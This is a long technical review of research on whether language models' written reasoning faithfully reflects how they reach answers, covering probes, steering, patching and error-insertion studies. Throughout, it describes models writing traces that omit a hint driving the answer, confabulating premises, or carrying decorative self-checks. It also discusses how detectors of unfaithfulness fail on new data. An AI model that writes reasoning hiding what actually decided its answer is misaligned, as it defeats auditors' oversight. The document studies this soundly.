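| An answer in the text | Use earlier positions, or delete the sentences that state the answer | The probe is not copying a stated answer | The remaining text doesn't imply the answer |
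| Difficulty or confidence | Train a probe on the question alone, or use the same problems in both groups | The trace adds something to the question | The addition is unrelated to difficulty |
| Style | Train classifiers on word counts, length and a text encoder | The probe beats those classifiers | No reader of the text could do as well |
| Wrong answers | Test right and wrong answers separately | The probe does more than detect errors | Confidence and the type of error play no part |
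| A lucky layer | Repeat the search over layers with shuffled labels, and choose the layer on training data | The best score is unlikely to be luck | The probe detects faithfulness |
| A capable probe | Use a control task whose random labels carry over to new data | The score exceeds what the probe can get from words or positions | The model uses the information |
| Re-reading | Match the original weights and prompt, and compare the activations | The activations are the ones the model had while writing | The probe has interpreted them correctly |

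## Does the model use the answer that the probe reads?

A probe can pass all of these controls even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. To check, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected. In small instruction-tuned models, pushing the activations along the probe's direction often changes the answer to a yes-or-no question. The same method had almost no effect on a reasoning model, even on a task where a probe could read the model's answer. Three attempts to control the carries in addition problems also failed.

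### Why readable information can be idle

Because layers only add to the residual stream, information can stay in an activation after the model stops using it. A probe can succeed along any direction in the activation that separates its examples, even if no later layer responds to that direction. In the arithmetic problems that Kudo and colleagues used, probes could read a value that the answer didn't depend on about as well as one that it did.

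The model may also use a direction for something other than what the probe's label suggests. In the puzzles about invented categories, for example, the direction Li, Yang and colleagues used to detect the answer seems to have represented a word ending. Angdembay and colleagues cite Elazar and colleagues (2021) on the difference between information that can be decoded from a model and information the model uses, and they treat steering as evidence separate from their probe scores.

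### Three ways to change an activation

Steering adds a vector to an activation. Removal deletes the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction. Patching replaces the activation with one from another run. If u is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, removal changes an activation h to

h′ = h − (h · u)u.

In the earlier two-number example, the probe's direction was w = (2, −1), and a positive dot product with w meant the probe leaned towards yes. The table shows what each edit does to the activation (2.5, 1).

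| Edit | New activation | Dot product with w |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2.5, 1) | 4 |
| Steering: subtract w | (0.5, 2) | −1 |
| Removal of w's direction | (0.9, 1.8) | 0 |
| Patching from a run with activation (1, 3) | (1, 3) | −1 |
| Control: add (1, 2) | (3.5, 3) | 4 |

A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model's output, so a changed answer doesn't by itself show that the probe's direction matters. The control vector (1, 2) has the same length as w but is at right angles to it, so pushing the activation along it leaves the dot product at 4. When an activation has thousands of numbers, there are countless such vectors, and researchers choose among them at random. For patching, a suitable control is to copy the activation from a run in which the property has the same value.

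Removing one direction may leave the same information readable along others, so amnesic probing, introduced by Elazar and colleagues, repeats the removal. The researcher trains a probe, removes its direction, and trains another on what is left, until new probes do no better than guessing. If the model's output then changes more than it does after removing the same number of random directions, the model was using the information.

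### Steering yes-or-no answers

Cox and colleagues steered with the vectors from their own probes, most of which had predicted the answer with an AUROC above 0.9 before any reasoning. At the layer where the probe worked best, they changed the activation at every token after the prompt to

h′ = h + αw.

A positive α pushes towards yes and a negative one towards no. The researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed towards the opposite answer, increasing the strength in steps of 2 up to 20. For the control, they drew a new random vector for each question, with the same length as w and at right angles to it.

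These edits are large. The vector w is the difference between the average yes activation and the average no activation, so a strength of 1 would move one average onto the other. The weakest edit they tried moves activations twice that far, and they repeated it at every token. At high strengths the models often stopped producing a recognisable answer, and most of the experiments ended early for that reason.

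Steering along w changed more answers than steering along random vectors, the control, for all five instruction-tuned models on all four tasks. The gap was widest for the two largest models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, because random vectors had less effect on them. Cox and colleagues plot the share of answers changed at each steering strength but give no overall figure. Changing over half of the answers would mean little without the control, since a model reduced to guessing between two options would change half of them, and the control did level off at around 50%. The evidence for an effect specific to w therefore comes from the strengths at which w changed many answers and random vectors changed few.

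Random vectors are also a fairly weak control. The vector w comes from real differences between activations, so it is likely to affect later layers, while a random vector may lie mostly along directions that have little effect on them. A stronger control would use another meaningful vector, such as one that separates long questions from short ones. If that vector changed as many answers as w, the effect would not be specific to the answer.

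The experiment also doesn't change the activation that the probe read. The probe uses the colon at the end of the prompt, and the steering starts at the next token. The steering continues until the model has written its answer, so it could act directly on the final choice. Shuffling the options rules out a simple push towards the letter A, but not a push towards whichever option means yes. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this. They claim to have found a direction that influences the answer and is available before the reasoning, but leave open whether steering changes a pre-committed answer.

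In the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, steering changed hardly any more answers than the control did, even on Anachronisms, where the probe's AUROC was above 0.9. The paper suggests that reasoning models depend less on this direction and more on the tokens they write, but allows that its method may be too weak for such models. Either way, a high AUROC did not predict whether steering would work.

### What models write when steered

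Cox and colleagues then looked at the traces in which steering had produced a wrong answer, expecting two patterns. In non-entailment, the premises are true but don't support the answer. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. In confabulation, the model invents a premise that does support the answer. A model steered towards yes on a question about Lionel Messi wrote that he is a basketball player.

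GPT-5-mini judged whether each trace contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from the premises. To check its consistency, Cox and colleagues had it rejudge a random 200 of the traces. The original verdicts on those 200 roughly indicate how common each verdict was overall.

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises true** | 5 (sound reasoning) | 40 (non-entailment) |
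| **At least one false premise** | 47 (confabulation) | 108 (hallucination) |

More than half of the traces had both faults, a combination that Cox and colleagues call hallucination. In the second round of judging, 81.5% of the traces got the same label as in the first, and the number labelled hallucination rose.

Hallucination became more common as the steering got stronger, which suggests that some of the changed answers came from a general breakdown in reasoning. Cox and colleagues argue against that explanation, partly because a model must still be able to reason to invent a falsehood that supports the new answer. This seems right for the 47 confabulated traces, but it doesn't apply to the 108 incoherent ones.

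They also argue that non-entailment shows the answer changing by a route that bypasses the written reasoning. Non-entailment does show that the reasoning alone didn't determine the answer. But an intervention applied only while the model was writing its answer could have the same result, so these traces don't show that an early answer persisted through the reasoning.

Confabulated traces are hard to classify as faithful or unfaithful. Steering may have made the model select a false premise to justify an answer it already had. It may also have changed how the model represented Messi, in which case the trace would accurately report an altered internal state. The experiments also don't show how often models write such traces without steering.

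### A weaker result for unfaithful errors

Angdembay and colleagues steered with a different kind of probe, the one that separates faithful from unfaithful traces among Llama's wrong answers. A push of six standard deviations along the probe's direction produced a flip rate of 22%, compared with 8% for a push of the same size in a random direction.

The test used 51 traces, so these rates correspond to about 11 and 4 flips. If the two rates came from separate sets of traces, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The push was also large, and the researchers used only one random direction. Random directions differ in how much they disrupt a model, so testing several would show how unusual 22% is. Angdembay and colleagues say they measured the effect indirectly, and they present the result only as a sanity check. The result is weak evidence that Llama uses whatever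 the probe reads.

### Carries in addition problems

Addition allows a stricter test, because the intermediate values are known and changing one of them changes the correct result by a known amount. In 2315 + 1428 = 3743, the units add up to 13, and the carry raises the tens digit from 3 to 4. If an intervention made the model treat that carry as 0 and changed nothing else, the model should answer 3733. An intervention that disrupted the model more generally would rarely produce that answer.

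*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* applies this test to AI2's Olmo-3-7B at different stages of its training. The early version had learned from example answers, and the final version had also been through preference training and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Before the model began reasoning, linear probes predicted the carry into a column with 71% accuracy in the early version and 74% in the final one, averaged over layers. Always guessing the more common value would give 57%. Two-thirds of the way through the trace, accuracy was 57% in the early version and 61% in the final one.

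The study then tried to change the carry in three ways.

| Intervention | Outcome in the early version | Outcome in the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Steering along the carry probe's direction at one token | No more effect than random directions | No more effect than random directions |
| Swapping a learned part of the activation between two problems | Predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 cases | Predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 cases |
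| Patching the eight tokens before the column's calculation | Predicted answer in none of 64 cases | Predicted answer in none of 64 cases |

The second intervention swapped about half of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, but it rarely produced the right change.

The model may still use the carry information despite these failures. The steering moved each activation only as far as the average for the opposite carry, at a single token and layer, whereas the yes-or-no experiments pushed at least twice as far as the gap between the averages, at every token. After the smaller edit, the model may still be able to work out the carry from the digits at other positions. It may also spread the carry over several tokens or layers, or represent it in a form that these methods miss. The results do show that editing a direction that a probe can read is not always enough to control the computation.

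Patching worked better for Kudo and colleagues, but mainly when they copied activations from the written steps rather than from the question. Their results on arithmetic problems therefore give little causal evidence that the model used the values a probe could partly read before the reasoning began, and more evidence that it used the values that became readable during the reasoning.

### Available early, settled late

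The Olmo study also uses forced answering to find when the model's answer becomes stable. It counts a model as committed only once its answer is correct and stays correct at every later cut, so a model that settled early on a wrong answer would never count as committed.

The study collected traces from three versions of Olmo and had each version answer partway through every trace. Halfway through, between 0% and 19% of the answers were stably correct, depending on which version wrote the trace, which version answered, and how long the numbers were. The range was 0% to 44% after 80% of the trace and 40% to 84% at the end. The models committed to an answer late, even though they could often give the correct one before the reasoning began.

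A smaller experiment with 100 two- and four-digit problems shows the same pattern more clearly.

| When the model answers | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, without reasoning | 99% correct | 98% correct |
| After two-thirds of its own reasoning | 19% correct | 17% correct |
| After all of its own reasoning | 89% correct | 95% correct |

The dip may occur because a model stopped in the middle of a column gives the partial result it has just written, even though its activations still contain the information needed for the full answer. The study raises this possibility but doesn't settle it. Forced answering may therefore make commitment appear later than it is on tasks whose traces contain many partial results.

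The study contrasts these late commitments with results from probes that read carries, not the final answer. The similar accuracy it reports for those probes comes from comparing the two versions of the model, not the start and end of a trace. Before the reasoning, probes for the digits of the answer did no better than always guessing the most common digit. The study therefore doesn't contain a case where a probe reads the final answer early while the model's own preference keeps changing. Its evidence supports only the narrower claim that a model can have readable intermediate values, and be able to answer at once, even if its answer isn't stable through the reasoning that follows.

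### Removing shared concepts

Researchers can also remove many directions at once. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers treat each direction as a concept. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used these concepts in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* to compare a model's direct answer with its answer after reasoning.

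They ran each question with and without a trace, kept the cases where the two answers agreed, and listed the concepts active at the answer position in both runs. They then subtracted these shared concepts from the activation in the run without a trace and measured

Δp = P(answer, original activation) − P(answer, activation without shared concepts).

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, Δp is 0.6. The table gives the average over layers for three of their five models.

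| Model | LogiQA (logic) | ARC-Easy (school science) | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.17 |

Removing unshared concepts had almost no effect, whether they were matched to the shared ones by number or by the size of the edit. The shared concepts were also important in the run with a trace. The low values on GSM8K are harder to interpret. Δp can't exceed the probability the model originally gave its answer, so if the model is unsure without reasoning, Δp will be small whatever effect the concepts have.

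Wang and colleagues also measured how closely the active concepts in the two runs matched, but this was a poor guide to the effect of removing them. Of the cases with above-median alignment, 54% had an above-median Δp, compared with about half if the two measures were unrelated. Two runs can therefore activate much the same concepts without those concepts contributing much to the answer, which a comparison of active concepts can't show without the removal.

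It is less clear that concepts matter because both runs share them. When Wang and colleagues instead removed the same number of the most strongly active concepts, shared or not, the effect was slightly larger than when they removed shared ones. Shared concepts may matter mainly because strongly active concepts tend to appear in both runs. Some influential concepts also had no counterpart in the written trace, so a high Δp doesn't show that the trace reports what drove the answer.

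The test also can't show whether the model uses an early answer, because the test reads and edits activations when the model answers. By then, any information the model needs for its answer should be active, whether it settled on that answer before the first step or in the last one.

### Which early readouts have causal support

| Readout | Intervention | Causal support |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer before the reasoning, small instruction-tuned models | Steering at every later token | Yes, for the direction |
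| Yes-or-no answer before the reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B | The same | Almost none |
| Carries, Olmo-3-7B | Steering, swapping and patching | None that is reliable |
| Partly computed values in the question, Qwen2.5-7B | Patching | Little |

There is clear causal evidence only for yes-or-no answers in small instruction-tuned models. That evidence supports a causal role for the direction, but not for the activation the probe read at the colon. Han and colleagues also tried to intervene on their models' activations, but the interventions failed the researchers' own checks, so the results aren't evidence for or against the models using early answers.

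A more direct test would remove the answer's direction at the colon, leave every later token alone, and check whether the answer changes more often than after a random removal of the same size. If it did, that would show that the model uses what the probe reads there. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because later tokens can attend to the whole question and the model could compute the answer again. Researchers would then have to remove the information from every token of the prompt, as amnesic probing would require, without damaging the model's ability to process the question.

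## Does an early answer make the written reasoning unfaithful?

The argument for internals depends on a link between when a model reaches its answer and whether its trace is faithful. Timing alone seems to be very weak evidence of faithfulness. A model can have its answer from the start and still report its reasoning accurately, or it can reach its answer late because of a hint that the trace never mentions. Whether the answer depends on the written steps is a separate question, and the results of experiments that edit those steps vary widely across tasks and models.

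Lanham and colleagues accepted that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. They argued only that there is no strong reason to expect it to be, since it doesn't change the answer.

### When the answer depends only on the text

Tests that cut or corrupt a trace check whether the answer depends on the text. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist argues that full dependence on the text is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. A model may solve an easy question in a single pass, then report the result in both the trace and the answer. The trace can then accurately describe how the model solved the question even if the answer doesn't come from the trace. Conversely, the wording of a trace could carry a hidden message, so that the answer depends entirely on the text but not for the reason a reader sees there.

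nostalgebraist also doubts that this kind of dependence is desirable, and gives a thought experiment. A machine takes over someone's voice and makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian. It hands back control just in time for them to name the main language of Paris. If they say "French", they tell the truth and fail the test. A model that ignores an error inserted by an experimenter is in much the same position.

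Cox and colleagues raise a similar case in which the model itself makes the mistake. It might have the right answer internally, write reasoning that leads to a wrong one, and then give the right one anyway. They think this behaviour is perhaps preferable but would still count as unfaithful. Calling it unfaithful seems correct, since the model's own trace doesn't explain its answer. The label is harder to defend when the experimenter wrote the faulty step, because the trace is then not the model's own account of its reasoning.

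### Four cases

An answer can form early or late, and it may or may not depend on the written steps. It depends on them if it would have been different had the steps come out differently. In each of the four combinations, the trace can be faithful or unfaithful, as these invented examples show.

| | Faithful trace | Unfaithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Early answer, independent of the steps** | The model sees at once that 15% of 80 is 12 and writes out the calculation it used | The model takes B from a hint, derives B, and would have answered B whatever it wrote |
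| **Early answer, dependent on the steps** | The model guesses that 221 isn't prime, then checks and finds that 13 × 17 = 221 | The model takes B from a hint and argues for it, but would have dropped B if the argument had failed |
| **Late answer, dependent on the steps** | The model counts the digits one by one and reports the total | A hint tips several doubtful steps towards B, and the trace never mentions it |
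| **Late answer, independent of the steps** | The model tries two methods, writes that neither works, and says it is guessing | The model lists the strengths of two job applicants, then chooses by their names |

A probe that finds an early answer can place a trace in the first two rows, but it can't choose between the columns.

The check on 221 is easy to mistake for post-hoc reasoning. A probe might predict "not prime" throughout, and forced answering might give the same result. Deleting the check wouldn't change the answer, because the model was already likely to give it. We would see that the check mattered only if it had turned out differently, for example if every division had left a remainder. Something like this happened in R1's trace about Python, where the model started with one answer and replaced it at step 38.

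*Drop the Act* (2026) would count the check on 221 as performative, because it gives that label to every step after the point where forced answering first produces the correct answer. But it uses the label only to measure what it calls temporal faithfulness, which it separates from whether the premises entail the answer and whether the visible steps caused the model's computation. A valid proof followed by a long restatement does badly on temporal faithfulness even though its premises entail the answer.

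Jo describes the car-wash error as an early answer that didn't depend on the written steps. The activation evidence for that account was weak, but the error illustrates how written reasoning could be sensible yet irrelevant to the answer.

There is better evidence for the case in which an unmentioned hint acts late. *Thought Branches* (2025) took unfaithful traces from 40 MMLU problems with hints, cut them off at successive sentences, and had the model continue each partial trace with the hint removed from the question. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to backtrack, an effect the paper calls "nudged reasoning". The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.

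These curves show how the text affects a model that hasn't seen the hint. The original model had the hint in its prompt throughout, so it may have settled on the answer earlier than the curves suggest. But if the bias did build up step by step, the written reasoning can be unfaithful even when the model settles on its answer late.

### Hints that act through the text

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. They tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 3 4B on science and general-knowledge questions. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking an option. When the models switched to the hinted answer, at least 80% of their traces didn't mention the hint.

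They then applied two other tests to those traces. In one, they replaced the trace with an ellipsis, left the hint in the prompt, and counted the trace as faithful if the answer changed. More than 20% passed in many settings, and 60% passed for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares. In the other, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time, then asked for an answer without a trace. They counted the trace as faithful if forgetting any step changed the answer. This test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces passed for every combination of dataset and hint.

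Both tests measure whether a model uses the content of the steps, so passing them doesn't show that the trace gives the real reason for the answer. The tests can also rank models differently. Gemma did better than the Llama models on the ellipsis test but worse on the forgetting test.

Another experiment separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace. Let c be the trace that the model writes without the hint and c′ the one it writes with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

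direct effect = p(hint in prompt, c) − p(no hint, c),

indirect effect = p(no hint, c′) − p(no hint, c),

with both averaged over questions. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.05 with neither the hint nor its trace, 0.25 with the hint alone, and 0.55 with only the trace that the hint produced. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.50, so most of the influence goes through the text.

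With the professor's hint, the confidence interval for the indirect effect excluded zero for all three models on all three datasets. The direct effect was larger for Gemma on two datasets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. Metadata hints worked mostly directly, and black squares mostly through the trace. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, was an exception, because the trace it wrote with a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

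A defender of the hint test can accept all of this and still call the traces unfaithful. If a model writes a one-sided case for B because a professor suggested B, the text will push readers, including the same model without the hint, towards B. Any persuasive rationalisation would have this kind of indirect effect, but the reader wouldn't learn that the model argued for B because of the professor's opinion.

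Zaman and Srivastava would call such a trace incomplete, and they see the hint test as a measure of whether a model reports a known influence. Their mediation result is strong evidence that these traces play some part in the answer, but much weaker evidence that the traces are faithful. Calling the omission incompleteness does not help an auditor who needs to know what decided the answer.

They also argue that models often omit a hint because a short trace can't include everything. To test this, they sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. With the professor's hint and k = 16, the probability was close to 0.9 for Gemma but below 0.5 for the two Llama models. It hardly rose for the other hints.

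The probability that at least one of k traces mentions the hint rises with k, even if the rate of mentions stays the same. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability for 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. An auditor who read only one of them would usually see no mention. The text judge also detected mentions unreliably, with 36% precision and 31% recall. However, the ellipsis and forgetting tests gave the same overall results when Zaman and Srivastava kept only traces without any of the hint's words.

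### Measuring dependence inside the model

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, used activation patching to measure whether a model uses the reasoning in its context. They ran each model on one prompt with reasoning and one without. At one layer at a time, they copied activations from the second run into the positions of the reasoning in the first, and recorded how far the log-probability of the answer fell. As a control, they patched the same number of random positions outside the reasoning. Their mediation index for a layer is

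index = (reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop).

The index is 0 if the control drop is larger or if both drops are negligible. A drop of 0.4 with a control drop of 0.1 gives an index of 0.6.

On 20 questions from StrategyQA, whose questions take several facts to answer, the average over layers ranged from 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for a small Phi model. On ten questions from TruthfulQA, nearly every value was zero and the highest was 0.009. The paper interprets values near zero as a sign that models may bypass the reasoning.

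A simpler explanation for the near-zero values on TruthfulQA is that the only "reasoning" in those prompts was the sentence "Let's think step by step", which gave the models no steps to use. For StrategyQA, the supporting facts came from the dataset, not from the models. An average over all layers will also be low if a model reads the reasoning in only a few. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that patching a late layer misses information the model has already moved from the reasoning to other positions. Their results list identical figures for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B in every column, which looks like a copying error.

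The index may be more useful for comparing problems. For DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model, it ranged from 0 to 0.87 across 20 grade-school maths problems and was exactly 0 on five of them. If those differences are real, we can't infer much about any one trace from a model's average.

### Errors spread more on hard tasks

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested dependence by inserting errors into traces with correct answers. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model could ignore the error, point it out and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often it followed the error.

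| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (exam questions) | BIG-Bench Hard (harder reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors spread more on tasks that were harder for the model. This fits the earlier finding that R1's answers become readable sooner on easy questions than on hard ones. The third model, which was trained on R1's outputs, followed fewer errors and showed no consistent trend.

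The kind of error differed between the datasets, so Jia and Mu ran further comparisons. When they changed numbers in hard multi-step arithmetic, Gemma followed the error 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% for number changes on GSM8K. Verbal errors on GSM8K also had little effect (6.5%). But Gemma followed number changes only 16% to 19% of the time in two other hard tasks, about logical expressions and counting objects. Gemma apparently follows an error only if it affects a calculation the model is doing.

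The size of the contrast between datasets also depends on the labels. In a random sample of Gemma's BIG-Bench Hard traces, two annotators found that errors had spread in 24%, compared with 44% under the study's own labels. The annotators' figures were 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the datasets rank in the same order but the gap between them is smaller. Separating ignored errors from corrected ones was harder still. The share of ignored errors among the remaining traces ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge's instructions.

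Jia and Mu say that a model that ignores an inserted error may still be reasoning faithfully, because they measure how the text affects the answer, not whether the text reflects the computation. On easy questions, a competent reasoner should ignore the error anyway, as in the example of the person who says "French". These results therefore show when an answer depends on the text, which helps in deciding how to test a trace, but they don't show whether the trace is faithful.

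### Does a step's influence fade along the trace?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how much each step affects the model's confidence. They corrupted one step, removed all later steps, and compared the correct answer's margin over its closest rival before and after:

score = 100 × (margin before − margin after) / |margin before|.

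If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the score is −50, which means corrupting the step made the model more confident of the correct answer. The experiments used Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, with up to 100 examples per task.

On grade-school maths, average scores ranged from 61.5 for Gemma to 96.7 for Llama. On PrOntoQA, a set of formal logic problems, DeepSeek-Coder scored 84.3 and Llama 20.6, but Gemma scored −52.5 despite answering 99% of the questions correctly. Ye and colleagues call Gemma's reasoning there a post-hoc rationalisation. But a score that far below zero means that changing the text has a large effect on the margin, which is hard to reconcile with an answer that doesn't depend on the text. The score fits better with their other suggestion, that the written steps distract Gemma from an answer it could give without them.

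The paper also reports that a step's influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the trace and then fades. Its table of peaks shows a wider range, from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16. For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on PrOntoQA, the peak is at the last step, so there is no later decline. A decline is also hard to interpret, because corrupting a late step leaves all the earlier steps intact, and those may already be enough to produce the answer, as the paper acknowledges.

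Jia and Mu found a steadier decline. Inserted errors led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases when they came a quarter of the way through the trace, 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three-quarters. This is partly because an earlier error has more steps left to affect.

### Decorative steps

A step can contribute to an answer even if changing it alone has no effect. Suppose a model calculates 52 and then checks the result by another method. If someone corrupts the check, the model can still rely on the calculation. Zhao, Sun and colleagues therefore corrupt each step twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the earlier steps corrupted as well. Their score is the average of the two changes in the answer's probability, ignoring the sign:

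score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps corrupted|).

In the example, corrupting the check might change the probability by only 0.01 while the calculation is intact, but by 0.70 once the calculation is corrupted too. The score is 0.355, so the check counts as a step the model uses. A test that corrupted only the check would miss this. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) makes the same point about redundancy mathematically. If a trace contains k separate routes to the answer, at most 1/k of its steps should be individually necessary.

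Zhao and colleagues call steps with almost no effect "decorative". For a Qwen2.5 model on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Some apparent self-checks were decorative too, with about 12% scoring below 0.005 for Qwen and 21% for Nvidia's Nemotron. When the researchers corrupted the steps before such a check, the model gave a wrong answer even though the check contained what it needed to recover. A trace with a decorative check can look just like one that really checks an early guess, and a probe for the answer could give the same reading for both.

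Zhao and colleagues used these results to dispute the idea that reasoning is more faithful on harder problems, since AIME is hard and most steps still scored low. That doesn't directly contradict Jia and Mu, because the answer in a long trace may depend on the steps together even if no single step matters much.

Zhao and colleagues also found that later steps tend to score higher, the opposite of the declines in the other two studies. This is probably partly because they measure the answer's probability immediately after each step, when an early step may not have brought the model close to an answer. Such a step can score near zero even if everything later builds on it. The label "decorative" is therefore more convincing for a late self-check than for the first line of a calculation.

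### Judging a single trace

If a probe had read B from Llama's activations before the model wrote any of its derivation of B, that would show the answer was predictable at that point. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* recommends comparing such readings with which answer the model prefers, whether that preference lasts, and the results of causal interventions. If Llama also gave B when forced to answer at points throughout the derivation, B would probably have been its answer before it wrote the steps.

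An auditor still wouldn't know where B came from. Llama often solved these problems on a new attempt without the hint, so an early B could be its own solution. The auditor could remove the hint and sample again to see whether the early preference for B disappears. To test whether the derivation mattered, the auditor could change the numbers in it, both with the earlier steps intact and with them corrupted, and see whether the answer changes.

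The transplant method can estimate how much of the hint's influence passes through the written reasoning. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) applies it to 40 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter R1 model reached a planted answer without mentioning the hint. After every four sentences of a trace, it adds the text so far to the question without the hint and samples the answer 30 times. The samples show how the planted answer's probability changes over each trace and where it reaches 0.5.

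These additional tests are behavioural, except for any that intervene on the activations. They can identify what influenced the answer, but the auditor must then compare that with the reasoning written in the trace. An experimenter who plants a hint knows which influence to look for, but nobody knows this for an ordinary trace, so an early answer is at most a reason to examine the trace more closely.

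## Do the detectors hold up on new data, in larger models and under training pressure?

An auditor needs a detector that works on traces unlike those used to build it. Most detectors lose accuracy on such traces, and some do no better than chance. Probes trained on traces that a model wrote to justify a supplied answer fail on human-labelled traces, while probes trained on cases where a hint changed the model's answer sometimes succeed. Researchers have also read unstated content from the activations of much larger models, but a trace can leave something out without being unfaithful.

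### Unfaithfulness on request

Human-labelled traces are scarce. Only 221 of the unfaithful traces in FaithCoT-Bench come from Llama and Qwen, the benchmark's two models with public weights. Researchers who want more have to construct them, and the easiest way is to give a model the answer and ask for a convincing derivation.

Angdembay and colleagues did this with maths problems and seven open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They trained probes to distinguish the requested derivations from solutions the same model had found itself. The table compares the probes' AUROCs with those of a classifier that used only surface features of the text.

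| Model | Traces | Probe | Surface features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 248 | 0.786 | 0.665 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 277 | 0.772 | 0.545 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 229 | 0.757 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3-8B | 175 | 0.725 | 0.535 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 243 | 0.702 | 0.548 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 251 | 0.675 | 0.534 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 distilled, 8B | 81 | 0.627 | 0.473 |

The signal is statistically significant in all seven models, even after a correction for the search over layers. It is weakest in the two models trained on R1's outputs. Small differences between models mean little, because the scores depend on how the problems are split into training and test sets. Gemma 2's probe, for example, scored 0.600 on one split and 0.702 over ten.

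Angdembay and colleagues then tested both the probes and a second set trained on the hint-induced flips on the human-labelled traces, without retraining either. The table gives AUROCs averaged over all layers, because the best layer's score could be high partly by chance.

| Training traces (maths) | Human-labelled test traces | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested derivations | Incorrect answers | 0.431 (not significant) | not listed |
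| Requested derivations | Correct answers | 0.557 (p = 0.12) | 0.517 (p = 0.37) |
| Hint-induced flips | Incorrect answers | 0.616 (p = 0.017) | 0.484 (p = 0.74) |
| Hint-induced flips | Correct answers | 0.555 (p = 0.11) | 0.425 (p = 0.93) |

The probes trained on requested derivations did not transfer to either group. They reached an AUROC of up to 0.79 on other requested derivations, so a researcher who tested them only on those would have reported a working detector of unfaithfulness.

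The activations came from rereading each trace without the instruction, so the probes could only learn how the model represents the text of requested derivations. This plausibly explains the failure, because such derivations might be unusually direct or confident, for example, and unfaithful traces that arise without a request need not be. However, Llama's correct answers include only 26 unfaithful traces, so an AUROC of 0.557 doesn't rule out a modest overlap between the two kinds of trace. A linear probe could also miss a feature they share.

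The problem also affects probes for properties other than faithfulness. According to Angdembay and colleagues' summary, Kirch and colleagues found in 2025 that probes get worse when their training text differs from what the model writes in ordinary use. Kirch and colleagues predicted that current deception probes may fail for this reason when used to monitor a model's own outputs.

### Probes trained on hints

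The only significant transfer in the table is from the hint-induced flips to Llama's incorrect answers. Angdembay and colleagues planned two tests in advance, one for each model, and Llama's result remains significant after correction for both (p = 0.034). Still, the AUROC of 0.616 is too low for judging single traces and about the same as the text judge's 0.599 on these traces.

Question difficulty is unlikely to explain the transfer, though it may be part of what these probes detect in the flips. The probe given only the questions scored 0.413 on the human-labelled traces. A classifier trained on RoBERTa's summary of the text also failed to transfer, with an AUROC of 0.476.

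These controls don't identify what the two sets of traces have in common. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that in both, the written reasoning didn't produce the answer the model would have reached on its own. They acknowledge that this is only an interpretation for the human-labelled traces, and it is also uncertain for many of the flips, because Llama solved most of those problems on a new attempt without the hint. When they kept only the 47 flips from problems that Llama had failed repeatedly, the average AUROC was 0.596, almost as high as before, but no longer significant (p = 0.078). Another possible explanation is that both sets contain steps to which Llama assigns a low probability, which neither control measures.

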